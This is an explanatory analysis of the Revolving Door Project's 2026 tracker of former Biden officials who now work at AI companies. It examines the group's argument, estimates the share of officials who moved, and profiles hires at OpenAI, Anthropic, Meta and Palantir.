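# What the AI industry gains from hiring former Biden officials: the Revolving Door Project's August 2026 analysis

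## The Revolving Door Project and its argument

On 3 August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group in Washington, published *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), a list of people who held senior posts under President Joe Biden and now work in the artificial intelligence industry. Three of its researchers, Hannah Story Brown, Aya Dardari and Andrea Beaty, compiled the list, which started with 98 names and passed a hundred in an update a week later. On 12 August Dardari built on it in an analysis for the group's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Dardari argues that the hires help AI companies obtain loose rules and government contracts, and that the next Democratic administration should not put these people back in high office.

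Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded Biden in January 2025. The next presidential election is in November 2028, so the administration Dardari has in mind could not take office before January 2029. An incoming president has more than 4,000 posts to fill, by Politico's count, and most appointees leave when the president does. A change of party therefore leaves many well-connected people looking for work at once, and some of them hope to return when their party wins again.

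### What the revolving door is

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the industries that government regulates or buys from. In the law article *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) call moves from industry into government the "entrance" route and moves out of government the "exit" route. They examined the careers of 6,430 directors and executive officers at the companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American listed firms. Of these, 495 (7.7%) had worked in government before their current job, and 298 of the 500 companies had at least one of them. Only 128 of the 495 had joined a company in the same sector as their old agency, the kind of move that usually worries critics most. Everyone in the tracker has taken the exit route, and Dardari is concerned that they will return to government.

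People object to both routes. An official who expects a job in an industry may go easy on it while still in office, and occasionally this becomes a crime. Darleen Druyun, who bought equipment for the US Air Force, went to prison for nine months after approving a Boeing contract at an inflated price to improve her chances of a job there. Most cases involve no crime. Scott Gottlieb broke no law when he joined the board of the drug company Pfizer 83 days after leaving the Food and Drug Administration, but Eckstein and colleagues note that he drew criticism because he had just been running the agency that regulates drug companies. Critics of the entrance route worry that people from an industry bring its sympathies, or its clients, into government with them. In a letter her office published, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers counted at least 21 former lobbyists whom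 Trump had appointed or nominated to senior posts.

Defenders of the revolving door reply that regulators have to understand an industry and that companies need staff who understand the rules. On this "human capital" view, hiring a former official can make a company more likely to comply. Some scholars go further and argue that officials who hope to move to industry have a reason to be tough, because broad rules and vigorous enforcement raise the demand for people who know them. The law professor David Zaring thinks critics usually overstate the harms. Steven Pearlstein, writing in the Washington Post in 2003, conceded that companies do buy access this way but said that they have all learned to do it, so none gets a lasting advantage. That reply applies better to rivalry between companies than to the AI industry's influence on regulation. If every large AI company hires former officials,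 the hires may cancel out among the companies and still leave the industry as a whole better placed than the people who want it regulated. Eckstein and colleagues don't judge the revolving door in general, because they think its effects depend on the agency, the person's rank, the new job and how soon after leaving government the person takes it.

### Who the Revolving Door Project are

Jeff Hauser started the group in 2015 at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning think tank in Washington. He had been an antitrust lawyer at the Justice Department and then, according to the Revolving Door Project's biography of him, spent more than three years at the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. According to The Forward's *Meet Jeff Hauser, the Jewish gadfly pushing Biden to the left*, he first planned to press Hillary Clinton over her appointments after her expected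 win in the 2016 election. Hauser told Politico that progressives had gone into Barack Obama's transition in 2008 without any organisation and had lost. After Clinton's defeat, he turned to Democrats in Congress, and then to Biden.

The Revolving Door Project is small. Hauser had a staff of eight at the end of 2020, and the project's *Staff* page listed twelve employees and five fellows early in 2026. Its money comes through a fiscal sponsor, which collects and administers donations for a group under the sponsor's own tax-exempt status, according to the George Gund Foundation's *The Role of Fiscal Sponsors*. The project's *Support Us* page names the Goodnation Foundation as the current sponsor. Earlier grants went to CEPR. The Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grant-maker, gave $100,000 for the project in November 2021, according to its grant page *Center for Economic and Policy Research*,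 and the same amount in September 2022. By 2023 donors were paying Goodnation. Tax data in Grantable's *Goodnation Foundation Inc* show $34,998 that year from the Demand Progress Education Fund, the charitable arm of an advocacy group that had campaigned alongside Hauser. Hewlett's page *The Goodnation Foundation* lists a later grant for the project, and the Democracy Fund lists the project among its past grantees. Grants of this size would not pay a dozen salaries in Washington, so other donors must cover much of the budget.

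In its *About Us* statement, the group calls for a "corporate crackdown", a drive across the whole government against corporate wrongdoing, and says it wants power in the hands of dedicated civil servants instead of people who alternate short spells in government with longer ones in industry. The Forward points out that "revolving door" usually refers to lobbyists, whereas Hauser's staff will oppose someone who has merely led or worked for the wrong kind of corporation. Hauser says that taking a job in Silicon Valley does not make anyone a bad person, but that people with friends and a past there will find it hard to crack down on the place because, in his words, "you lose the distance."

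Most of the group's best-known fights have been with Democrats. In November 2020 it and Demand Progress led a "No Corporate Cabinet" campaign to keep business leaders out of Biden's government (Common Dreams, 2020). That month the Revolving Door Project (2020) and thirteen other organisations also wrote to Biden about the influence of Google, particularly that of its former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who was reportedly in line for a post (*Progressive Groups Urge President-Elect Biden Not to Appoint Former Google CEO*, 2020). The project also opposed Jeff Zients, Biden's choice to run the response to COVID-19, who had managed an investment fund and sat on Facebook's board. The Washington Post's editorial board objected to this sort of test. An unnamed Democratic operative, quoted in The Nation's *Progressives Shouldn't Be Afraid of Fighting Biden's Nominees*, complained that Hauser had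 spent Trump's first term researching appointees for a "then-fictitious administration" while other Democrats were trying to beat Trump.

The argument resumed in August 2024, when the columnist Matthew Yglesias urged Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate, to bring in more people with business experience. Kenny Stancil replied for the group in *Several Corporate Revolvers Got Into the Biden Admin and Made It Worse* (2024). The group uses "revolver" for someone who moves between business and government. Stancil named seven officials at the Justice and Commerce departments and blamed them for weakening Biden's economic programme. He also claimed some of the credit for keeping Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, out of the administration. One of the seven officials Stancil named was Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, whom the group attacked at more length in *The Corporate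 Revolvers Who Hurt the Biden Admin*. Dardari's analysis also mentions her as a leader of RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI and has OpenAI and Anthropic as partners.

The other reply, Henry Burke and Max Moran's *What We Talk About When We Talk About the Revolving Door* (The American Prospect, 2024), contains the nearest thing the group has to a rule. Burke and Moran oppose promoting unqualified people from business over civil servants and public-interest advocates who have spent their careers on the subject, but they do not oppose everyone with a corporate past. Their examples of good appointees include Gary Gensler, a former Wall Street banker who led the Securities and Exchange Commission under Biden, and Jonathan Kanter, a former corporate lawyer who ran antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department. They accept Ron Klain, who was a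 venture capitalist before he became Biden's chief of staff and a lawyer for Airbnb afterwards, because of his record in office. This rule does not exclude the people in the tracker, who all have the senior government experience that Burke and Moran found missing in the business candidates they opposed. The group's reason for excluding them has to be their AI jobs.

The Revolving Door Project has also criticised Republicans. It objected to Trump's choice of Linda McMahon as education secretary, and on 9 July 2026 it opened a list of "AI villains", which Fletcher Calcagno introduced in *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026). The list covers Trump's advisers on AI, such as the investor David Sacks, and company leaders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI. Some of the people on it have Democratic backgrounds. Common Dreams singled out Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, who worked in Bill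 Clinton's White House. In January 2026 the Revolving Door Project and eleven other organisations had complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, that the co-chairs he picked for a commission on AI had ties to large technology companies. The tracker of former Biden officials continued that campaign, and more articles followed. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote about the daughter of the Democratic leader in the Senate in *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer's Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us*, and Clarke (2026), in *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy*, profiled Jay Carney, once Obama's press secretary and now a partner at the investment firm SV Angel.

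### The argument, step by step

Dardari's piece is a polemic. It opens in a county in Georgia where residents have dry wells and rising electricity bills near a Meta data center, and it moves from there to company after company. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Most Americans are worried about AI and want the government to regulate it strongly.
2. AI companies want light regulation, and they want government contracts.
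3. Former senior officials bring the companies knowledge and access that serve both aims.
4. The companies are hiring former Biden officials partly to prepare for a Democratic return to power.
5. Therefore a future Democratic administration should not give these people high posts, especially in AI policy or procurement (the buying of goods and services for the government).

The first four are claims of fact, though some also include a judgement. The fifth is a judgement about what a president should do.

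Polls can test premise 1 if they include the right questions. A person may dislike a nearby data center without having a view on how the government should regulate chatbots, but Dardari moves quickly from one opinion to the other. The researchers cite a poll in the tracker in which 45% said the government does too little about AI's effects on children and young people, which is a large share but not a majority. The premise also includes a value judgement, that officials should do what the majority wants. Few Democrats would reject it outright, though many would make exceptions for technical questions.

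The evidence for premise 2 is in lobbying reports, contract records and the positions companies take on particular bills. The companies clearly want a great deal from Washington, since lobbyists took in nearly $300 million for AI work in the first three years or so after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bloomberg Government. But spending does not show what a company asked for, and one company may support a bill that another fights. The word "lax" in the analysis is also a judgment. A company that lobbies for preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, would say it wants one clear rule instead of fifty. Whether that rule would be weaker than the state laws depends on the text of the bill.

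The argument depends most on premise 3, for which Dardari offers the least evidence. The analysis lists people's old titles beside their new ones. Two of OpenAI's hires, for example, came from the Commerce Department office that hands out subsidies for chip factories. Dardari calls what such people know "invaluable" to an AI company and writes that former defense officials "could" give OpenAI an edge in winning contracts, but does not name a contract or a rule that any of them secured. The inference is reasonable, since companies seldom pay senior people for nothing. But the human capital view predicts the same hires, because a company that wanted only to follow the rules would also look for someone who had helped to write them. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing what companies got from government before and after such hires, or with and without them, and looking at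 what the people do in their new jobs.

Timing is also a problem. Someone whose friends are Democratic appointees cannot provide much access while Trump's appointees hold the offices. The companies are paying either for knowledge they can use now, and perhaps for contacts among career staff who stayed on, or for access they expect to use later.

The second possibility is premise 4, a claim about motive. The researchers write in the tracker that AI companies are "hedging their bets" on Democratic leaders. Testing this would require knowing when each company made its hires, what work it gave them, and whether it was also recruiting Republicans. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also hiring former Trump officials. A company might hire from both parties to hedge, or simply because it wanted people who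 know how Washington works. The hires may also reflect supply, since thousands of Biden's people needed jobs in early 2025 and AI companies had jobs to offer. The researchers partly concede this for career officials, some of whom may have planned to stay until the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, helped push them out. They answer that such people could have found work outside AI, which is fair but doesn't explain why the companies wanted them.

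Premise 4 also assumes that these people will matter again when the Democrats next hold power, and this assumption is better supported. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a former official of Biden's Federal Communications Commission founded a forum to shape the Democratic position on AI before 2028, with senior figures from both administrations on its advisory council. The circle from which the last two Democratic presidents drew their staff clearly expects to have a say in the next Democratic administration.

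Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. They concern what companies gain while former officials work for them, whereas the conclusion concerns how those people would behave after returning to government. The argument therefore also needs the premise that they would favour their old employers, or at least go easy on them. Hauser's remark about losing distance supplies this premise, which can be tested by looking at officials who came from an industry and then regulated it. Eckstein and colleagues cite some support, a 1979 study in which William Gormley found that appointing people from the regulated industry made favourable decisions at the Federal Communications Commission more likely. There are also counterexamples, and the group itself provided one when Stancil praised Kanter for turning on big business "with the zeal of a committed convert".

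The remaining step is purely a matter of judgement. Dardari wants these people kept out because, in Dardari's view, a Democratic administration should be waging a "fight against Silicon Valley". A reader who does not want that fight has much less reason to accept the conclusion. Dardari also makes two demands, one broader than the other. Keeping a former OpenAI employee away from AI policy and decisions about buying AI requires only the extra premise about old employers. Keeping the same person out of the "upper echelons" would also rule out a senior job in, say, veterans' health care. That requires believing either that working in the AI industry impairs a person's judgement generally or that companies hire former officials partly because they may return to government.

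## The head count

The case for keeping these former Biden officials out of office starts with how many of them there are. Three researchers counted them by compiling a list by hand, and their choices about whom to include affect what the total means.

### How the researchers built the list

The Revolving Door Project's researchers ran what they call targeted searches for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. They checked job histories against professional biographies and government records. They judged seniority from each person's title and scope of work, but they give no minimum rank. The former posts Dardari mentions range from second-in-command of a Pentagon policy office to policy adviser at the Department of Homeland Security.

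A company qualifies if its business depends heavily on AI, and merely using AI products is not enough. The researchers include nine kinds of organisation:

- hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers
- developers of AI products, including chatbots
- AI developers that concentrate on defense
- makers of AI hardware
- industry associations and lobbying groups
- consulting firms that focus on AI, including some that have AI companies as clients
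- AI startups
- investors with prominent stakes in AI startups
- holding companies with a prominent AI business

The criteria cover far more than the companies that build AI models. Dardari's description of the industry in the analysis includes the five biggest defense contractors. The criteria also depend on the employer, not the job. Someone who manages a child safety project at Meta counts the same as someone who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, and a former official who joined Amazon to work on its retail business could still qualify. Yet the researchers write as if the jobs were political. They call it "revealing" when former officials choose to help AI companies "shore up their political power". Some people on the list plainly do that kind of work, but the criteria don't require it.

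The word "Democrats" poses a similar problem. The tracker's introduction describes the people listed as "senior level Democrats" who are likely to hold power in a future Democratic administration. That fairly describes most political appointees, but the list also includes career officials, who get their posts through competitive selection and serve presidents of both parties. The researchers concede this but do not say how many career officials they counted. A career official who lost a job under Trump is a "former Biden official" only in having worked for the government while Biden was president, and has no special claim to a post under the next Democratic president.

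### The totals

The Revolving Door Project's total rose from 98 to "over 100" in the tracker's first week. The Revolving Door Project (2026) dates the latest version to 16 September in its list of publications, where the summary still gives the total as "over 100".

The researchers had also widened the investor category by the second version. On 3 August it covered venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. By 10 August it covered "venture capital firms and investment firms". Some of the new names may have come from this change, though the researchers do not say whether any did. The rise is not evidence that AI companies hired many former officials that week. The category could also grow much more, because many large investment firms now hold stakes in AI startups. A firm must be a prominent enough investor to qualify, but the researchers have not said how they judge this.

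In the analysis for the Revolving Door Project, Dardari gives counts for four employers: 22 revolvers at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military and other government agencies. These 48 people make up less than half the list, even if the total is still 98. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 36 of them, a little over a third of the list.

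Dardari ranks Meta third, so no other employer should have more than nine. The fifty or so people the analysis leaves out must therefore work for at least six other organisations, and probably many more. Amazon is likely to be one of the larger ones, since the tracker's introduction lists it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but Dardari gives no figure for it. Palantir seems to be in the analysis because of its government contracts, including its work for the immigration authorities, and not because it hired many people. So the analysis of lobbying and contracts at the four companies it covers directly concerns fewer than half of the people the proposal would keep out of high office.

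The Palantir figure is also inconsistent. The heading gives three, but the text counts and names only two former Biden officials with national security experience. The third may have a different background, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. The discrepancy is a third of Palantir's total but doesn't change the overall picture.

Dardari reports that OpenAI's hires had worked at the Commerce, Defense, Justice and Treasury departments and the White House, among other places. Anthropic's came from Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, State and the White House. All nine of Meta's came from the State Department or the White House, neither of which enforces competition or consumer protection law against companies like Meta, so the usual worry about regulators joining companies they used to police does not fit these nine very well. Some people held several posts and appear under more than one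 agency, so the counts by agency need some care.

### What share of Biden's officials this is

The researchers looked for Biden officials at AI companies and found about a hundred. They did not trace where each member of a fixed group of officials went, so their method cannot determine whether one official in ten went into AI or one in a hundred.

The tracker is also more likely to include some people than others. A head of public policy usually has an online biography that mentions the White House, while a lawyer or an engineer may have no public profile. The true number is therefore probably higher than the tracker's, and the missing people are probably less political than those listed.

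Official figures allow a rough estimate of the share. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the conflict-of-interest rules for the executive branch, asks every agency each year how many full-time political appointees it took on. From Biden's inauguration to the end of 2021 the answer was 2,819. These included:

- 250 people in posts that require Senate confirmation
- 576 presidential appointees who did not need confirmation
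- 692 political members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top layer of managers
- 1,138 people in Schedule C posts, a class of confidential and policy jobs such as chief of staff or special assistant

The other 163 fell outside these categories. The Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* reports 855 appointments for 2024.

Adding the two years together would count some people twice, because an appointee who changes posts can appear again. Counting the appointees who had to sign Biden's ethics pledge avoids this, because those who moved directly from a post where they had already signed did not have to sign again. Agencies reported 2,765 such appointees in 2021 and 723 in 2024, about 3,500 in total. If 2022 and 2023 were like 2024, Biden appointed about 4,900 people over the whole term. That is many more than served at any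 one time, because appointees come and go quickly. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, Schedule C peaked at 1,686 people under Biden and the political part of the Senior Executive Service at 774.

The pool should also include career officials, since the tracker includes them. The Partnership for Public Service counts 8,127 career members of the Senior Executive Service at the end of Biden's term and 5,837 in January 2026. Most of the 8,127 were still in government, so AI companies could not readily hire them. The drop of 2,290 is a better estimate of how many became available, though it is low because promotions will have replaced some of the people who left.

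The size of the share depends on which of these groups goes into the pool:

| Pool | People | 100 people as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed and other presidential appointees and political senior executives, 2021 only | 1,518 | 6.6% |
| All political appointees, 2021 and 2024 only | about 3,500 | 2.9% |
| All political appointees, if 2022 and 2023 were like 2024 | about 4,900 | 2.0% |
| The same, plus the fall in career senior executives | about 7,200 | 1.4% |

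The bottom row matches the tracker's mixture of political and career officials most closely. The top row also has some merit, because the researchers were looking for senior people and many Schedule C jobs are assistants' jobs. But it leaves out everyone who joined after 2021 and assumes that everyone in the tracker held one of the higher posts. A reasonable guess is that about 2% of the officials who could have made the move appear in the tracker. If the researchers' searches missed as many people as they found, the true share who moved would be about 4%.

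A much better estimate would need a complete record of who held which senior post. The government does not have one, so it is understandable that the Revolving Door Project searched by hand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the official website supposed to provide this record. In July 2025 the site covered 10,540 political and career positions. GAO's *Federal Workforce Data* (2026) reports that at least seven government bodies and at least 130 Senate-confirmed posts were missing. Some posts seemed to appear twice, and the identification numbers meant to follow each appointee from job to job were inconsistent.

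### Compared with what?

Even an exact share would mean little without a comparison. Law firms, banks, consultancies and universities also hire former officials. If 2% of Biden's officials went into AI, that would be striking if 1% went into banking, but much less so if 15% went to law firms. The researchers have not applied their method to any other industry. They also have not adjusted for growth, although a company hiring staff of every kind will hire some former officials.

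The data for a comparison may exist. The law requires certain senior officials to notify their ethics office in writing when they start negotiating for a job outside the federal government, and to name the prospective employer. The Office of Government Ethics counted 2,725 of these notices in 2024, Biden's last full year. The researchers say they hope to expand their list through freedom-of-information requests. A sample of the notices, if agencies would release them, would help the argument more than another fifty names, because it would also cover officials who were talking to employers outside AI.

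Hiring from earlier administrations would be another useful comparison. In 2021, when Biden succeeded Trump, agencies required financial reports from about 2,400 departing political appointees in the three main categories, according to the Office of Government Ethics. Most of them presumably came from Trump's administration. Someone could search for those people, and for Obama's appointees, at technology companies in the same way. Anthropic did not exist when Obama left office and OpenAI was barely a year old, so comparing individual AI companies would be of limited use. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (then called Facebook) were already large, and Obama's former press secretary Jay Carney became an executive at Amazon. If those companies hired as many Obama officials as Biden officials, their recent hires would look like a long-standing practice in the technology industry, with AI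 as the latest reason for it.

The tracker also leaves out Republicans by design. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project's own list of "AI villains", but he is not one of the 22. Because the tracker covers only one party's officials, it cannot show whether the companies are hedging by hiring from both.

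### What the number can support

The list is good evidence that the hires happened because it names people and their employers, the researchers ask for corrections, and anyone listed by mistake has good reason to complain. A few errors would not change the finding that dozens of people with senior experience under Biden now work for AI companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic employ the most.

Dardari goes further and writes that Biden's staff have "flocked" to the leading firms. Two per cent is a small share to describe that way, unless other industries attracted even fewer. The tracker offers no evidence on other industries or on whether the hiring is speeding up.

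The share of all appointees who joined the industry may matter less than the share of those who worked on AI, computer chips or military technology. Most of Biden's officials did not work on these subjects, and few AI companies would want to hire them. Suppose that 200 officials worked closely on these subjects and 40 of them are now in the industry. The companies would then have acquired a fifth of the government's recent senior experience in the field, and a Democratic president who refused to appoint any of the 40 would have noticeably fewer experienced people to choose from. If the group had 2,000 members, the 40 would make up only 2% of it, and excluding them would make little difference. The researchers have not counted this group. Dardari identifies two OpenAI hires from the office that ran the chip subsidies, for instance, but does not say how many senior people worked there.

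## The careers of the people named

Dardari names thirteen of the 48 former officials whom the Revolving Door Project counted at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Palantir. The analysis lists their old posts and most of their new ones, but no dates. The dates matter because someone who joined a company in 2024 still had friends in senior government posts, which was mostly no longer true by the spring of 2025. The table also includes Elizabeth Kelly, who is not one of the thirteen, because she comes closest to the usual picture of an official joining a company she used to oversee. She ran the government's AI Safety Institute before moving to Anthropic.

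The dates when people joined OpenAI come from *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (Burke, 2026), an investigation for the news site The Lever. The other dates come from biographies, announcements and press reports. Seven rows have no dates because their only source is Dardari's analysis. The last column is a judgement based on positions and titles, and several people would fit more than one description.

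| Person | Post under Biden | Left | Joined | Present job | Likely main use to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina Mulligan | Chief of staff to the Army secretary | By February 2024 | February 2024 | Leads national security work in OpenAI's government business | Contacts, how agencies buy |
| Sasha Baker | Acting under secretary of defense for policy | Between September 2023 and August 2024 | August 2024 | Head of national security policy, OpenAI | Contacts |
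| Morgan Dwyer | Chief strategy officer of the chip subsidy programme, Commerce | By August 2024 | August 2024 | Head of policy operations, OpenAI | Policy |
| Benjamin Schwartz | Director for national security in the same programme | By early August 2024 | August 2024 | Managing head of infrastructure partnerships and policy, OpenAI | Policy |
| Joel Meyer | Deputy assistant secretary, Homeland Security | By November 2023 | After November 2023 | Head of federal civilian business, Anthropic | How agencies buy |
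| Tarun Chhabra | Coordinator for technology, National Security Council | 2025 | 2025 | Head of national security policy, Anthropic | Policy |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the AI Safety Institute, Commerce | 5 February 2025 | March 2025 | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic | Subject expertise |
| Benjamin Della Rocca | National Security Council staff | – | – | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Kristine Lee | National Security Council staff | – | – | Anthropic | Unclear |
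| Molly Montgomery | Deputy assistant secretary for Europe, State | – | – | Director of public policy, Meta | Contacts |
| Alicia Romano | Senior adviser on cyber and emerging technology, National Security Council | – | – | Manages public policy work, Meta | Policy |
| Steven Schram | Various State Department posts | – | – | Manages a child safety project, Meta | No evident link to influence |
| Thomas Puppi | Director for cyber plans and operations, Defense | – | – | Senior counselor, Palantir | Subject expertise |
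| Jared Lang | Policy adviser, Homeland Security | – | – | Deployment strategist, Palantir | How agencies work |

For some of the dates, the sources give only an earliest or latest limit. Baker was still acting under secretary when she spoke to reporters in Seoul on 15 September 2023, according to a photo caption in Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI*. ChinaTalk's *The CHIPS Act and National Security*, an interview from the week before that law's second anniversary on 9 August 2024, already calls Schwartz the "former" director. Meyer joined another AI company, Domino Data Lab, before he went to Anthropic. Domino announced his appointment on a Thursday, 16 November, which implies the year was 2023.

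### What each of them could bring

A former government buyer could give a company the most direct help in selling to the government, but none of the posts in the table was a purchasing job like Darleen Druyun's at the Air Force. Meyer has the most obvious experience of federal sales, and much of it comes from industry. Before he joined Biden's Department of Homeland Security, he worked with government clients at the companies Predata and Dataminr. According to Intelligence Community News' *Domino Data Lab adds Joel Meyer*, his task at Domino was to build the public sector business and seek FedRAMP authorisation, a security approval for cloud software that federal agencies use.

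Domino valued Meyer's time in government, which ExecutiveBiz's *Former DHS Leader Joel Meyer Named Public Sector President* reported he would draw on to strengthen the company's ties with federal agencies. But by the time he joined Anthropic, he had worked on government business at three companies, with less than three years at Homeland Security in between. Atlantic Council's *Joel Meyer* lists his job at Anthropic as head of federal civilian business. Anthropic has since given its top public sector job to Teresa Carlson, whom FedScoop's *Anthropic taps Microsoft, AWS alum Teresa Carlson to lead public sector work* describes as a veteran of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. An AI company can evidently learn how agencies buy by hiring from other technology companies.

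Lang's job at Palantir may also be closer to sales and support than to lobbying. Joseph Larson, who now works at OpenAI, once held the same title, deployment strategist, at Palantir, and Potomac Officers Club's *Joseph Larson* describes his work as support for defense, intelligence and cybersecurity missions. Puppi's background in cyber operations would be useful to any company that sells software to the military, but the title "senior counselor" doesn't make clear how Palantir uses that background.

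Dwyer and Schwartz bring knowledge of policy. Dwyer worked on more than 75 cases for the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and she directed work on export controls at the White House science office before moving to the chip subsidy programme. She now leads the development and coordination of OpenAI's public policy positions, according to SERC's *Morgan Dwyer Biography* (2025). That fits Dardari's account well, because Dwyer shapes what OpenAI asks of governments and has seen from the inside how they decide.

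The subsidy office where Schwartz worked examined chip companies' finances to work out how little it could pay them to build in the United States. Schwartz told ChinaTalk that the office's information on parts of the industry was "better than any other collection on the planet." OpenAI needs enormous numbers of chips, and The Org's *Benjamin Schwartz* lists Schwartz's current job as infrastructure partnerships and policy. Two years spent learning what chipmakers want would be valuable in that job even if no official ever spoke to OpenAI again. In the interview Schwartz declined to discuss non-public information about particular companies, and any duty to protect their secrets would have continued after the move, so OpenAI can properly use only Schwartz's general understanding of the industry.

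Chhabra's case does not fit the claim that companies hire former officials to get lax rules. His work at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, included leading the development of US policy on export controls, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. At Anthropic he argues for keeping those controls. In Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from the summer of 2026, he said that without them China might now be in the lead. The rule Anthropic wants is strict, but it mainly hampers the company's Chinese competitors and the American companies that would like to sell them chips. Anthropic may have hired Chhabra because he already agreed with it, which would have given it a persuasive advocate.

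Baker's main asset is probably her contacts. She told the same podcast that she talks to governments around the world every day about how they could use AI and what dangerous people might do with it. She said the job lets her stay part of the conversations she used to have at the Pentagon, but "from a totally different vantage point." The host, Colin Kahl, had been her colleague there and introduced both guests as good friends. According to Nextgov, she has also been taking OpenAI's engineers to meet people in Congress, the White House and the Pentagon. Much of this work is explaining the technology, which officials need someone to do, but an AI company that does it also influences what they think the problems are.

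Perry World House's *Sasha Baker* records that she was national security adviser to Elizabeth Warren, one of the revolving door's best-known critics in the Senate. The Revolving Door Project would normally count that background in her favour, so she is an awkward person for the group to exclude.

A job advertisement provides more direct evidence that OpenAI wants people whom officials trust. OpenAI's *Head of Government Cyber Integration* describes a candidate who has held senior cyber or intelligence posts and has "deep credibility" with agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA). The person would also help recruit more government cyber experts. Credibility with an agency is partly a matter of expertise, but the advertisement lists it in addition to experience, so OpenAI clearly sees a use for it. Benjamin Merkel, at Anthropic, is more likely to have been hired for his contacts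 than most of the people Dardari names. He was Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025 and then became a legislative analyst for the company, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Most senators keep their seats when the White House changes hands, so his contacts would have stayed in government longer than those of someone who knew only Biden's appointees.

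AI companies can also gain contacts from people who did not serve in Biden's government. In August 2025 Anthropic formed an advisory council whose members, listed in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, came from both parties. Two of them, Mike Kuiken, a former adviser to the Senate's Democratic leader, and Josh Hodges, a former official of the first Trump administration, sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Six months later the commission had a witness biography of Chhabra on file. USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) gives his fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution in the heading and his Anthropic job in the text. This connection through Kuiken and Hodges is more concrete than any in Dardari's analysis.

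Montgomery's contacts are probably most useful abroad, because her State Department bureau dealt with European governments and European regulation matters a great deal to Meta. Her work could be important to Meta even if it has little to do with a future Democratic administration. Romano's advisory post on cyber and emerging technology is closer to Meta's concerns in Washington. Schram's path from the State Department to a child safety project suggests no particular use of influence, although legislators often attack Meta over child safety.

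Some hires seem to be for subject expertise, though the categories overlap for almost everyone at this level. OpenAI hired Ronnie Chatterji, the Commerce Department's former chief economist, as its first chief economist to study AI's effects on growth and jobs. But McKay pointed out in *OpenAI Expands Leadership Team with High-Profile Former Government Officials* that Chatterji had also coordinated the chip subsidy law, which might help OpenAI develop its own chips.

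Kelly's case looks the most troubling. An official told TIME that she helped develop Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning. She then became the first director of the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, where she oversaw agreements that let the institute test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported her departure on 5 February 2025, and by March she was at Anthropic. A critic could reasonably ask whether she was already thinking about the job when she dealt with the company.

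But the agreements were voluntary, and the institute also made one with Anthropic's main competitor, so it is hard to see what favour Kelly could have done Anthropic. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes her present job as making sure that AI benefits humanity, which is grand and vague but does not suggest lobbying. Dardari could have used her as the leading example but leaves her out of the text.

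### Mulligan's move from the Pentagon to OpenAI

Mulligan was Barack Obama's paralegal and the first person he hired for his Senate campaign. She then spent more than 15 years in the Defense and Justice departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council staff. Between government jobs, according to Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*, she was acting vice president for national security at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. A Democratic administration would normally want to rehire someone with her background.

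Dardari gives Katrina Mulligan's government post as second-in-command of the Pentagon office that oversees special operations. Mulligan did hold that post, but the Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan* lists a later one, as chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, the secretary of the Army. Burke's article quotes Seth Harp, a journalist who covers special operations, on how Mulligan's old special operations office might help OpenAI win money from the classified "black budget". That theory is less convincing if her most recent and probably strongest contacts were in the Army secretary's office. Burke does not identify any black-budget contract that OpenAI has won, though a secret contract would be difficult to find.

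In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. It hired Mulligan the following month. In *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), an interview with her old law school, UCLA School of Law, she described her work as designing safeguards for the use of OpenAI's technology, and structuring and negotiating agreements with the Defense Department and other national security customers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by June 2025 she had four projects under way, with the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the defense industry. OpenAI won a large Pentagon contract the same month.

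She said she left government because she had become convinced that the decade's most important national security decisions would be made "not in government but at AI companies." This explanation is plausible for someone who had watched large departments try to adopt new technology, though people usually describe their own career moves kindly. Critics can also use it, because if she is right, people who move to AI companies take part in public decisions without the duties of public office, and voters have some reason to care who they are.

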